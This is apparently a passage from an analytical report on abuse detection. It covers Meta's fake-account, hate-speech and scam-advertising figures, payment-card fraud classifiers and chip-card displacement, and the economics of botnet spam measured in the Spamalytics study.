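A Facebook engineer wrote in January 2012 that attackers often reacted to a new protection quickly, "sometimes within hours", and usually started on Friday nights, when fewer staff were at work. In 2011 spammers were tricking people into pasting harmful code into their own browsers. Once Facebook blocked this well enough, the spammers switched to a fake video plugin that victims had to install. The spam continued, but the engineer counted the change as progress because installing a plugin takes more effort, so fewer people would presumably do it.

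### Fake accounts removed and fake accounts remaining

Meta, which owns Facebook, publishes a count of the fake accounts it removes and an estimate of how many remain. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) gives yearly totals compiled by VAB, a trade body for video advertising. VAB's members compete with Meta for advertisers, but the counts come from Meta.

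| Year | Fake accounts removed from Facebook (billions) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.34 |
| 2019 | 6.50 |
| 2020 | 5.80 |
| 2021 | 6.50 |
| 2022 | 5.80 |
| 2023 | 2.62 |
| 2024 | 4.33 |
| 2025 | 3.50 |

The estimated share of accounts that are fake has changed much less. In 2019 Facebook put it at about 5% of 2.45 billion accounts, according to Truthdig's *Facebook Says It Axed 3.2 Billion Fake Accounts in Last Six Months*. The company kept to 5% for a long time, Social Media Today notes, before giving lower figures in 2025. The quarterly figures for that year come from two reports that Meta filed under the European Union's code of practice on disinformation (Meta; Meta 2026).

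| Quarter | Fake accounts removed | Estimated fake share | Share of which users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1 billion | 3% | Monthly |
| Q2 2025 | 687 million | 4% | Monthly |
| Q3 2025 | 692 million | 4% | Daily |
| Q4 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% | Daily |

Part of the rise in the share of fake accounts from 3% to 5% may come from the switch from monthly to daily users halfway through the year. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that prevalence stayed steady in most areas in the first half of 2026, with nudity and violent content as the two exceptions, so the share of fake accounts presumably changed little.

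Removals fell by almost half between 2019 and 2025, while the share of accounts that were fake ended about where it had started. The number of removals is a poor guide to the amount of abuse. Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook attributed a record 2.2 billion removals in one quarter to a rise in automated attacks. The count also leaves out accounts that Facebook blocks at registration, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts at millions a day. Better blocking at registration would therefore reduce removals even if attackers tried just as often.

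Facebook removed 687 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2025, many of them within minutes of their creation. Fake accounts made up an estimated 4% of its monthly users, or about 120 million of a little over 3 billion, so most of the removed accounts can never have been part of that share. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the remaining 120 million or so are new accounts awaiting detection, which would mean that Facebook is keeping pace, or old ones that the classifiers can't tell from real people, which would mean that there is an error rate they can't get below.

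Meta told a committee of the British Parliament in May 2026 that its automated systems had found 99.9% of the accounts it removed in the last quarter of 2025 before any user reported them (Meta, 2026). The figure excludes fake accounts that neither the software nor users noticed, so a filter that missed half of all fake accounts could still score 99.9%.

The 5% figure is also a rough estimate. Meta's staff review a limited sample of accounts and judge which are genuine, and Meta publishes the result as a whole number, so a fall from 5.4% to 4.6% would not show. Meta's filings to investors now use another measure, the share of people on any of its apps who have only accounts that break the rules, so somebody with one genuine account and ten spam accounts does not count as violating. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) puts this share at under 5% of daily users in the fourth quarter of 2025, an increase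 that Meta attributes to a change in its method.

### The prevalence of hate speech

Facebook at first reported how many hateful posts it removed. It removed 7.5 million in the six months to March 2019 and 11.4 million in the next six, according to Truthdig. Removals rose from 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 22.5 million in the second, according to AdExchanger's *The Amount Of Hate Speech Facebook Found On Its Platform Doubled*. Either people were posting much more hate speech or Facebook was finding more of it. Of the hate speech Facebook removed in early 2019, it had found only about 65% before users reported it, according to Fortune, so detection had plenty of room to improve.

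Prevalence, the share of content views that are hate speech, is a better measure. Facebook first published it for the third quarter of 2020, when it was 0.10% to 0.11%. A year later it was 0.03%. Facebook credited both better detection and changes to its news feed that showed people less hate speech, so the classifiers cannot account for all of the fall.

Since then, the prevalence of hate speech has been roughly flat, after its earlier steep fall. According to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, a company spokesperson said it was stable throughout 2025, and hate speech was not among the exceptions Meta named for the first half of 2026. Meta's other long series, the share of accounts that are fake, is about level with 2019.

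Improvements in Meta's other prevalence figures can be short-lived. At the end of 2025, violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from about 0.19% of views to about 0.15%, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to adjustments to its detection software. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to 0.20% or 0.21%, which Meta attributed to real-world events. This is ordinary concept drift, since those events were not a response to the classifier.

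Over the same months, nudity and sexual content on Facebook fell by almost a third, from 0.10%–0.11% of views to 0.07%–0.08%. Meta says it achieved this by using large language models to close gaps in enforcement. But it had also said in March that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, so some of the drop may come from the change in measurement.

### Changing rules and disputed labels

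A social network's rules on hateful posts are choices about what people may say, and the company can change them overnight, whereas an email provider can assume that an advertisement for fake pills will still be spam next year.

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer moderation mistakes. It dropped several restrictions on what users could say about immigration and gender, and limited automated scanning mostly to serious violations. It also began replacing its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. By the middle of the year it had cut wrongful enforcement in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today reported a fall in the share of hateful content that Meta found before users reported it.

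Meta also began publishing its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025 this was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, according to Social Media Today. In the first half of 2026 it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta prefers to say that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all posts, but precision is more useful to a user whose post has been removed. The two measures are consistent because Meta removes under 1% of posts, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and about a tenth of those removals are mistakes.

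Meta's policy change can reduce both false positives and misses without any improvement in the classifier. Once Meta drops a rule, removing a post that used to break it counts as a false positive, which Meta can avoid by no longer enforcing the rule. Leaving the post up no longer counts as a miss, so the post also drops out of the prevalence figure. Stable prevalence in 2025 therefore does not mean that people saw the same amount of what Meta would have called hate speech under its 2024 rules.

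The report that Ynet describes found that threats of violence and hate speech grew fourfold after Meta cut back its moderation, but Meta questioned the report's conclusions. The report and Meta's stable prevalence figure could both be correct. Researchers using a broader definition of hate could find an increase that Meta's measure leaves out, and a fourfold rise in the number of hateful posts could leave prevalence almost unchanged if few people viewed them. Settling the dispute would require applying the same definition to views sampled before and after the change.

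People disagree about which posts break the rules, even when the rules are fixed. Stein and colleagues found this with spam, where a friend request from a stranger is normal in some countries and intrusive in others. They wanted different models for different regions. Hate speech is harder to judge, since the same word can be an insult, a quotation or a joke between friends.

These disagreements have a surprisingly large effect on the prevalence figure because the abuse is so rare. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 views, five of which are really hate speech. If they catch all five but also wrongly label one in a thousand of the harmless views, they add about ten more, and the measured prevalence is 0.15% instead of 0.05%. Making reviewers slightly stricter or more careful could therefore change the figure more than years of work on the classifier.

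At the end of 2025, the measured share of Instagram views that included nudity rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. If so, the earlier figure was too low, and people had been seeing about 50% more nudity than Meta had reported. The reviewers' labeling habits presumably affect classifiers too, since a model trained on inconsistent labels will copy the inconsistency.

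### Coded wording

Spammers have to disguise their messages from the filter while keeping the offer clear to the recipient. People who post hate speech often write for an audience that shares their vocabulary, which gives them more freedom to disguise their meaning. In 2014, for example, writers on the far-right blog The Right Stuff began putting three sets of brackets around the names of people they believed were Jewish, but the sign became widely known only in 2016. Others replace slurs with ordinary words or emoji.

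A word filter soon learns to block "V1agra" because no honest sender spells it that way, but ordinary words used as code are harder to filter. If a group starts using the name of a fruit as an insult, nearly all posts containing the word will still be about fruit, so blocking it would produce mostly false positives. The classifier has to use the rest of the post, the person it addresses and the people who repeat it. By the time reviewers have learned the code and labelled enough examples, the group may have switched to another word, since it only has to tell its members. By the reasoning of Stein and colleagues, the choice of word is the easiest feature for an attacker to change.

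Predators have used a similar disguise, buying advertisements that look harmless but lead to child sexual abuse material on other websites. In October 2026 Meta announced a language model that looks for this "signposting", according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). Meta said it had also improved its checks on where an advertisement leads, which is harder to disguise than the wording, and had built an AI agent that tests Meta's defences for weaknesses. Language models may be better than word counts at spotting hints, but Meta has not published how many of these advertisements the new model catches.

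The direct way to test a hate-speech classifier would be to freeze it and run it on later posts, as researchers have done with spam and phishing filters. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers prevalence, removals, the share of posts found before users reported them, appeals and restored posts, but it doesn't include such a test. The results would be harder to interpret than those for spam. A classifier from December 2024 would do worse on posts from February 2025 even if the language had stayed the same, because some of the posts it was trained to remove were now allowed. Researchers would have to relabel the new posts under the old rules to separate changes in policy from changes in language.

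### What Reuters found about scam advertisements

Unlike hateful posts, fraudulent advertisements earn Meta money directly. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of the news agency Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about this business. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints his article with the later ones in the series.

According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95% probability that the advertiser was committing fraud. Likely scammers below that level could keep advertising, but had to pay more to win Meta's advertising auctions.

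Meta's 95% threshold is not unusual in itself. Sahami and colleagues required 99.9% before their filter blocked an email. A 95% threshold makes sense if a wrongful ban does about nineteen times as much harm as a missed scammer, and a small business that depends on Facebook for customers could lose a great deal. In PPC Land, Nicole Pruess, who teaches advertising technology, questions whether Meta could lower the threshold without catching legitimate firms. But the ratio depends on whose losses Meta counts, because the victim bears most of the loss from a missed scammer while Meta collects the scammer's payments.

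Charging suspected scammers more for ads lets Meta act on doubtful cases without banning the advertiser. This resembles the strategy of Stein and colleagues, who wanted to make attacks unprofitable, except that Meta receives the extra money attackers pay. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the aim was to reduce scam advertising, and that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

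Other limits had less to do with uncertainty. A small advertiser could receive at least eight strikes for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some large ones received more than 500. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. The manager noted that revenue lost from legitimate advertisements blocked by mistake counted toward the limit. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

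Some scams also didn't break Meta's rules. Police in Singapore gave the company 146 examples, and its staff found that only 23% violated its policies. The others, including promotions for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", so even a perfect classifier trained on those policies would have approved them. Meta also made little use of user reports, which Stein and colleagues had called one of the defender's two advantages. Safety staff estimated in 2023 that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

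Stone said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected one. He said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far in 2025. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams, or because users stopped reporting them when nothing happened. Removal counts, like Google's advertising figures, omit whatever the company never finds.

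### What the classifier could do and what Meta chose

Meta's advertising business in China comes closest to an experiment in stronger enforcement. The Chinese government blocks Facebook at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on it to foreigners. In 2024, Meta calculated that about 19% of its revenue from China came from advertisements for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team with stronger enforcement tools, and by the end of the year the share had fallen to 9%.

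Meta then asked the team to pause, and later disbanded it, after what a document calls an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). It also lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, that Zuckerberg had not ordered it disbanded, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

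The classifiers can hardly have worsened so much in a few months, so most of the 19% in early 2024 was abuse that Meta could have stopped with tools it had or could quickly build. However, the figures are internal estimates of revenue, not harm, and Reuters saw only some of the documents. If the team had continued, it might also have lost ground as advertisers learned to avoid its new methods. Meta staff expected something similar in May 2025 when they proposed closing a group of accounts, noting that advertisers could soon use others and that "It's likely the revenue will return."

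There is no similar comparison for fake accounts and hate speech. Meta gains less from leaving a bot in place than from keeping a paying customer, though bots inflate its user numbers. Removing more hateful posts would mean more wrongful removals, which Meta decided in 2025 were the more serious problem. The remaining hate speech therefore reflects that decision as well as the difficulty of identifying it, and the published figures do not separate the two.

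Meta's plans for scam advertising show how a choice can look like a technical limit. In documents that Reuters saw, managers estimated that ads for scams, gambling and banned goods brought in 10.1% of revenue in 2024. They aimed to cut that share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Managers planned this levelling-off before anyone could know how far the classifiers could reduce the share, though on a chart it would look like an error floor.

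## Payment card fraud

Card fraud is easier to count than abuse on social networks. Cardholders want their money back, so they have good reason to report purchases they did not make, and industry bodies add up the losses every year. Researchers have also tested fraud classifiers on tens of millions of real payments.

### How a bank scores and labels a payment

When somebody pays by card, the shop asks the bank that issued the card to approve the payment. The bank's fraud system has a second or so to score it, using features such as the amount, the shop, the country and the cardholder's usual purchases. The bank refuses the payment immediately if the score is high enough. Investigators check other suspicious payments soon afterwards, often by phoning the cardholder. Banks learn of much of the remaining fraud only when customers read their statements and dispute a charge.

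In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues modelled the later stages and ran the model on real European payments. About 304 of roughly 160,000 payments a day were fraudulent. The classifier ranked each day's payments, and investigators had time to check the top 100, so they quickly labelled about one payment in 1,600. The rest got their labels after seven days, when the system counted a payment as genuine unless a customer had reported it.

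During the seven days it takes for the remaining labels to arrive, the classifier can learn only from frauds that it already ranks highly, because investigators see only those. Suppose thieves find a new trick that produces 30 frauds a day, all with low scores. About 210 of these frauds go through before the first day's labels arrive. Seven days is also optimistic, because a customer may not read the statement until a month later. By then the fraud has spent three weeks in the training data as an example of a genuine payment.

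When a bank refuses a payment, the cardholder has no charge to dispute, so the bank never finds out whether it was fraud unless somebody contacts the cardholder. Suppose a classifier refuses 1,000 payments to a travel site and 600 of them were genuine. If the bank records all 1,000 as fraud, the next classifier learns that such payments are always fraudulent, when the true rate is 40%. If the bank leaves them out of the training data, the next classifier has fewer examples of the frauds that the old one detected best, and may miss them.

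One remedy is to let a small random sample of suspicious payments through, as Facebook's analysts did when they withheld a rule's response from some users. Letting through ten of the travel payments would allow about four frauds, so banks are reluctant. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also ruled out having investigators check many payments unlikely to be fraudulent just to collect labels, because card companies would not accept it.

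The quick labels from investigators are also a skewed sample. More than half of the top 100 payments may be fraud, compared with 0.2% of all payments, so a classifier trained only on these labels sees few ordinary purchases. In a later journal article, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues complained that most fraud-detection research makes unrealistic assumptions about when labels arrive and how systems obtain them.

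### What retraining achieved on real payments

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared ways of using the two kinds of label. Their data covered 21.8 million payments from September 2013 to January 2014 and another 7.6 million from the second half of 2014. A sliding-window classifier trained every day on the latest week of investigators' answers and on payments from the 16 days before that. An ensemble combined 16 classifiers, each trained on one day's payments, with one trained on the investigators' answers. Each day a new classifier replaced the oldest. The table shows how many of the 100 daily alerts were fraud.

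| Method | 2013–14 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, all labels together | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sliding window, late labels only | 54.0 | 54.9 |
| Investigators' answers only | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Sliding window on late labels, averaged with a classifier trained on investigators' answers | 69.7 | 65.7 |
| Ensemble, every member with an equal vote | 55.5 | 51.6 |
| Ensemble, investigators' answers given half the vote | 68.3 | 63.4 |

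The 700 answers investigators gave in a week were more useful than millions of older labels, provided the older labels did not outweigh them. The gain from keeping the two sets separate was about 10 to 13 frauds per 100 alerts.

To imitate a sudden change, the researchers also joined data from October 2013 to data from September 2014. The ordinary sliding window found 75.8 frauds per 100 alerts before the join and 39.1 in the month after it. The version that kept the labels separate fell from 78.8 to 59.4. In another of the three joined sets, the scores rose after the join, so some months were harder than others.

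Staffing limited the system more than the choice of classifier did. There were 304 frauds a day but only enough staff to check 100 alerts, so even a perfect ranking would have found only a third of the fraud. The best method found about 70 frauds a day, or 23%.

The 2018 paper *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* kept separate classifiers for old payments and investigators' recent answers, but let the operator adjust the weight of each. It also studied active learning, in which the system chooses which payments people should label.

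Unlike any of the 2015 tests, *Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection* (Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues, 2021) included a frozen classifier. The study used about 50 million online payments from 153 days, supplied by the payments company Worldline, and allowed seven days for labels to arrive. The frozen classifier was a neural network trained on the first two months and tested on the last 70 days, when it was roughly three weeks to three months old. Other versions were either rebuilt from scratch on the latest two months or adjusted using only the new payments.

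The main measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, is higher when frauds rank nearer the top of the day's list. A random order would score about 0.2% on this data, and a perfect order would score 100%.

| Upkeep | Area under the curve | Frauds in the top 100 | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 6.71% | 20.4 | – |
| Rebuilt every 30 days | 6.53% | 20.2 | 91 s |
| Rebuilt daily | 10.03% | 22.8 | 95 s |
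| Adjusted every 30 days | 9.70% | 23.3 | 42 s |
| Adjusted weekly | 10.29% | 23.0 | 10 s |
| Adjusted daily | 10.20% | 23.2 | 0.5 s |
| Ten networks, adjusted daily | 11.07% | 24.4 | 15 s |
| Ten networks trained to make different errors, adjusted daily | 11.61% | 26.2 | 21 s |

Updating the network daily raised the main score by about half, but investigators would have found only about three more frauds per 100 alerts. Adjusting the network monthly worked almost as well as adjusting it daily, while rebuilding it monthly was no better than leaving it alone. Both monthly methods used equally fresh data, so freshness can't fully explain the difference. The adjusted network kept what it had learned from older payments, which may have helped as much as the new data did.

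Lebichot and colleagues also tried a method that looks only for unusual payments and needs no labels. It scored 2.62%, far below the frozen classifier, so a bank could not use it to avoid the label problem.

The newest work is less encouraging about retraining. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) follows an isolation forest, another method that looks for unusual items, through four successive periods. Without retraining, its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retraining kept the score 6.4% to 9.5% higher but did not stop the decline, and the best retrained version scored only 0.22 in the last period. Some of the fall came from a drop in the fraud rate, from 3.49% to 3.13% between the second and third periods, because F1 tends to fall when there is less fraud to find. The version trained on the third period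 did best on the first period, before its training data existed, so it was probably a better model in general and not just a more recent one.

Late labels also make it hard to notice that a model needs attention. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) uses simulated payments to track which features drive a model's scores from month to month. In a model left unchanged after three months, the mix of features changed almost five times as much for fraudulent payments as for payments overall. A bank that tracked only the overall figure could miss this change, and it can't examine the fraudulent payments separately until customers report them.

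### The cheapest threshold leaves some fraud

Suppose a missed fraud costs 100 dollars and a wrongful refusal costs 5, for the annoyed customer and the lost sale. If a payment has probability p of being fraud, letting it through costs 100p on average and refusing it costs 5(1 − p). Refusing is cheaper when

100p > 5(1 − p), or p > 5/105, which is about 4.8%.

In general, the threshold is the harm from a wrongful refusal divided by the combined harm from a wrongful refusal and a missed fraud. Here a missed fraud does twenty times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, which is almost the reverse of the ratio that would justify Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers.

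Even such a low threshold leaves a good deal of fraud. Take 100,000 payments that a classifier has sorted correctly into three groups:

| Payments | Probability of fraud | Frauds | Cost of letting all through | Cost of refusing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 120 | $12,000 | $400 |
| 1,800 | 3% | 54 | $5,400 | $8,730 |
| 98,000 | 0.05% | 49 | $4,900 | $489,755 |

The bank should refuse only the first group. This stops 120 of 223 frauds, or 54%, and stopping any more would cost more than it saved. The remaining 103 are an error floor that comes from the costs as well as from the classifier. If the bank could text the customer to confirm the payment, for 1 dollar instead of 5, the threshold would fall to about 1%. Checking the middle group would then save more than it cost, and missed frauds would drop from 103 to 49. A classifier that could split the middle group into safer and riskier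 payments would also help.

The threshold also depends on the amount. With the same 5-dollar refusal cost, it is 20% for a 20-dollar payment and 0.5% for a 1,000-dollar one, so a thief who keeps purchases small faces a much more lenient filter. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, gives the average loss from a remote purchase with stolen card details as £300 in 2016 and £132 in 2025. UK Finance credits the fall to the one-time passcodes that banks now send to customers, but the cost formula would also give thieves a reason to make smaller purchases.

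Who bears the loss also affects when a bank should refuse a payment. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, notes that losses from purchases made with the card present are more likely to fall on banks, while other losses are spread over many merchants. If a bank bore only 10 dollars of each 100-dollar fraud, refusing a payment would save it money only when the probability of fraud was above 33%.

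The cost formula requires true probabilities, which many fraud classifiers do not produce. Because genuine payments far outnumber frauds, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained each decision tree on equal numbers of frauds and randomly chosen genuine payments. Such a classifier behaves as if half of all payments were fraudulent. Suppose it gives a payment a 95% chance of fraud, or odds of 19 to 1. Only 0.19% of all payments are actually fraudulent, so the true odds are about 19 × 0.0019, or 0.036, a probability of 3.5%. By the formula, the bank should let that payment through.

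### Fraud as a share of spending

The longest series comes from Britain. Levi and Handley (1998) put fraud at 0.38% of sales when the series began in the early 1990s. According to NCJRS, an American library of criminal-justice research, banks had been competing for customers since 1988 and had paid too little attention to fraud. The Home Office pressed them to act, and by 1995 fraud had fallen to half its 1992 level. Levi and Handley (2002) reported fraud at 0.145% of sales, after a rise over the previous two years.

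The next figures come from the payments association APACS. Professional Security gives its ratios for 2004 and 2006, and The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009) gives the ratio for 2008. The UK figures from 2016 onward are from UK Finance. For France, *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) gives total card spending and fraud for each year since 2015. It is published by OSMP, the payment-security observatory attached to the central bank. The French column is fraud divided by total card spending.

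| Year | Fraud as a share of spending, UK cards | French cards |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 0.38% | – |
| About 2000 | 0.145% | – |
| 2004 | 0.141% | – |
| 2006 | 0.095% | – |
| 2008 | 0.12% | – |
| 2015 | – | 0.074% |
| 2016 | 0.084% | 0.068% |
| 2017 | 0.083% | 0.058% |
| 2018 | 0.070% | 0.062% |
| 2019 | 0.084% | 0.064% |
| 2020 | 0.076% | 0.068% |
| 2021 | 0.063% | 0.059% |
| 2022 | 0.060% | 0.053% |
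| 2023 | 0.058% | 0.053% |
| 2024 | 0.060% | 0.053% |
| 2025 | 0.057% | 0.047% |

The British and French series both fall over the long run, with reversals that lasted for years. Britain's has been nearly level since 2021. France's was flat from 2022 to 2024 and then dropped to the lowest rate on record. The British figure for 2018 is probably wrong. Losses that year were the highest of the decade, so a ratio of 0.070% would mean that card spending jumped to about £960 billion and then fell back below £750 billion in 2019.

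By contrast, Australia's card fraud rate has recently risen. Indue's *Australian Payment Fraud 2025 Report*, a payments company's summary of industry figures, puts fraud at 70.2 cents per 1,000 dollars spent in 2023 (0.070%) and 78.8 cents in 2024 (0.079%). Most of the increase came from remote purchases overseas, where fraud accounted for 12.08 dollars of every 1,000 spent.

The ratio of fraud to spending can fall without fraud itself falling. French card fraud rose from €436 million in 2015 to €475 million in 2025, while card spending rose by 70%. British losses fell by only 4% between 2016 and 2025, while UK Finance's ratios imply that spending grew by about 40%. Some of the new spending is probably small, low-risk purchases that people used to make with cash. Moving them onto cards lowers the ratio even if the filters don't improve. But France's ratio fell in 2025 almost entirely because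 the fraud rate on internet purchases fell from 0.155% to 0.124%. OSMP attributes this partly to its own plan for securing remote card payments that skip the usual identity check.

UK Finance also estimates how much fraud banks prevented, which gives a rough catch rate by value.

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud prevented | £986.0 million | £1,333.3 million |
| Card fraud lost | £618.1 million | £594.9 million |
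| Share of attempted fraud stopped | 61% | 69% |
| Fraud cases with a loss | 1.82 million | 3.78 million |

Thieves attempted about 20% more fraud by value, but banks stopped more of it, and losses stayed about the same. Banks kept pace in that sense, although the number of defrauded cards doubled. The total for prevented fraud is less reliable than the total for losses, because a refused payment may have been genuine, and a thief who tries the same card three times may add to the total three times.

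### What happened after Britain adopted chip cards

The largest change to the British series came from altering the card instead of the classifier. A thief can copy the fixed data on a magnetic stripe onto a blank card, but a chip is much harder to copy. According to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud, says APACS*, British shops began using chips with a four-digit code on 1 January 2005, and the code became compulsory in equipped shops on 14 February 2006.

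Fraud in British shops fell from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to *Card fraud up by a quarter*. Figures from FashionCapital's *Fraud the Facts 2008* (2008), Electronic Payments International, Light Blue Touchpaper and UK Finance show that other kinds of fraud grew over the same period. The 2006 figures are calculated from the growth rates reported for 2007.

| Losses on UK cards (£ million) | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 |
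|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | about 99 | 144.3 | 169.8 | 36.9 | 4.7 |
| Fraud committed abroad | about 117 | 207.6 | – | 200.1 | 149.8 |
| Internet, phone and mail order | – | 290.5 | 328.4 | 432.3 | 423.5 |

Counterfeit losses dipped in 2005 and 2006, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, but then rose until 2008, because thieves copied the magnetic stripes still on British cards and used the copies in countries without chip terminals. In 2007 this happened most in the United States, where fraud on British cards had moved because the country still relied on magnetic stripes. American shops began adopting chips in large numbers only after October 2015, when the card networks made shops without chip terminals liable for counterfeit fraud. Counterfeit losses on British cards then fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2021. UK Finance credits the decline since 2008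 to chips in Britain and their spread around the world.

Some fraud may also have moved onto other countries' cards. An industry source told The Retail Bulletin that thieves in Britain seemed to be switching to foreign cards without chips, and that fraud on these cards had risen by 36% in half a year, but conceded that the switch was hard to prove. In British statistics on British cards, such a switch would appear as a fall in fraud.

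Displacement to online fraud is less certain. Remote-purchase losses rose by 21% during the first year of chips, but Electronic Payments International reports that they grew by 243% between 2001 and 2008 while online spending grew by 524%. The losses include phone and mail orders, so the comparison is inexact, but the risk per pound spent online probably fell. Thieves may have moved online because fraud in shops became harder, or because more people were shopping there. The 77% rise in fraud abroad in 2007 is stronger evidence of displacement, because spending by British travellers can hardly have grown that fast.

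Chips helped overall. British card fraud losses reached £609.9 million in 2008 and fell to £440.3 million in 2009, according to Electronic Payments International. PYMNTS reported a further fall to £365.4 million in 2010, the lowest since 2000. Losses were back up to £618.1 million by 2016, though card spending was also much higher.

Most remaining card fraud is remote, making up 71% of card losses in Britain, about 78% in France and 89% in Australia. In France, fraud accounts for 0.011% of spending in shops and 0.124% on the internet. This report has no comparable figures for France and Australia from before they adopted chips, so their current shares don't show how much fraud moved to remote payments.

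### Payments that customers make themselves

Thieves can avoid both the chip and the classifier by persuading customers to send the money themselves. British banks call this authorised fraud. Losses from it rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025, almost as much as all card fraud. Unauthorised losses of every kind fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million over the same period, but total losses still rose slightly. In France, fraud by manipulation reached €516 million in 2025, and its share of all payment fraud doubled in four years. Card fraud fell by about €46 million that year, but bank transfer fraud rose by €130 million. OSMP's *Présentation du rapport annuel 2025* (2026) describes fraud rates as under control but fraud as shifting elsewhere.

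Payments that scam victims make themselves are hard for a classifier to recognise as fraud, because the right person is using the right device and has passed every identity check. UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise they have been defrauded, so the labels can also arrive very late. These scams often begin with small payments that look ordinary, so when a large one follows, the bank's records show that the customer has paid the recipient before.

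## Measures against the spam business instead of the message

Chip cards cut fraud in British shops by taking away something thieves needed, without any improvement in the banks' classifiers. Some measures against spam have the same aim. To make money, a spammer needs computers to send from, a website, a way to take payment and somebody to ship the goods. If he loses any of these, he earns nothing until he replaces it, however many messages get past the filters.

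### What a spam message earns

In the late 2000s, much of the spam for pills, pirated software and fake watches came from affiliate programmes, which ran the online shops, took the card payments and arranged delivery. Independent spammers sent the advertisements and earned a commission on each sale, typically 40% to 50% for medicines.

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how many spam messages it took to make a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet whose infected computers fetched their address lists and message templates through relay machines. They ran eight of these relays and replaced the links in the templates passing through, so that spam the botnet would have sent anyway led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy recorded what visitors put in their shopping baskets and showed an error page when they tried to check out.

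| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages accepted by a mail server | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. The baskets came to $2,731.88 over 26 days, or about $7.90 per million messages.

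A spammer who paid someone else to send the messages would have lost money. Sending a million reportedly cost a little under $80, close to the $88 charged by a spammer Graham mentioned in 2002, and would have earned about $4 in commission. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves. The pharmacy spam also went to the same mix of email providers as the spam that spread Storm, which only the operators would send. An extra message cost them almost nothing, and their main expense was the labour of perhaps two or three programmers. The eight relays handled roughly 1.5% of the botnet, so the researchers estimated the whole pharmacy campaign's revenue at about $7,000 a day, half of which probably went to the affiliate programme.

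These estimates are rough. With only 28 purchases, chance alone could have made the count 20 or 40, and some payments might have failed. Kanich and colleagues strongly warn against applying their rates to other spam.

Cheap sending helps explain why Graham's forecast failed. If the 15 responses per million messages he cited were purchases, Storm's rate was almost 190 times lower, a bigger drop than the one he thought would ruin a bulk mailer. Storm's operators kept sending because their costs had fallen too. When filters halve the number of responses, a botnet owner can make up for it by sending twice as many messages.

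Better filters at the large providers would also have done little to reduce Storm's income. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none. Many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective protection, and most of the buyers probably had their accounts there.

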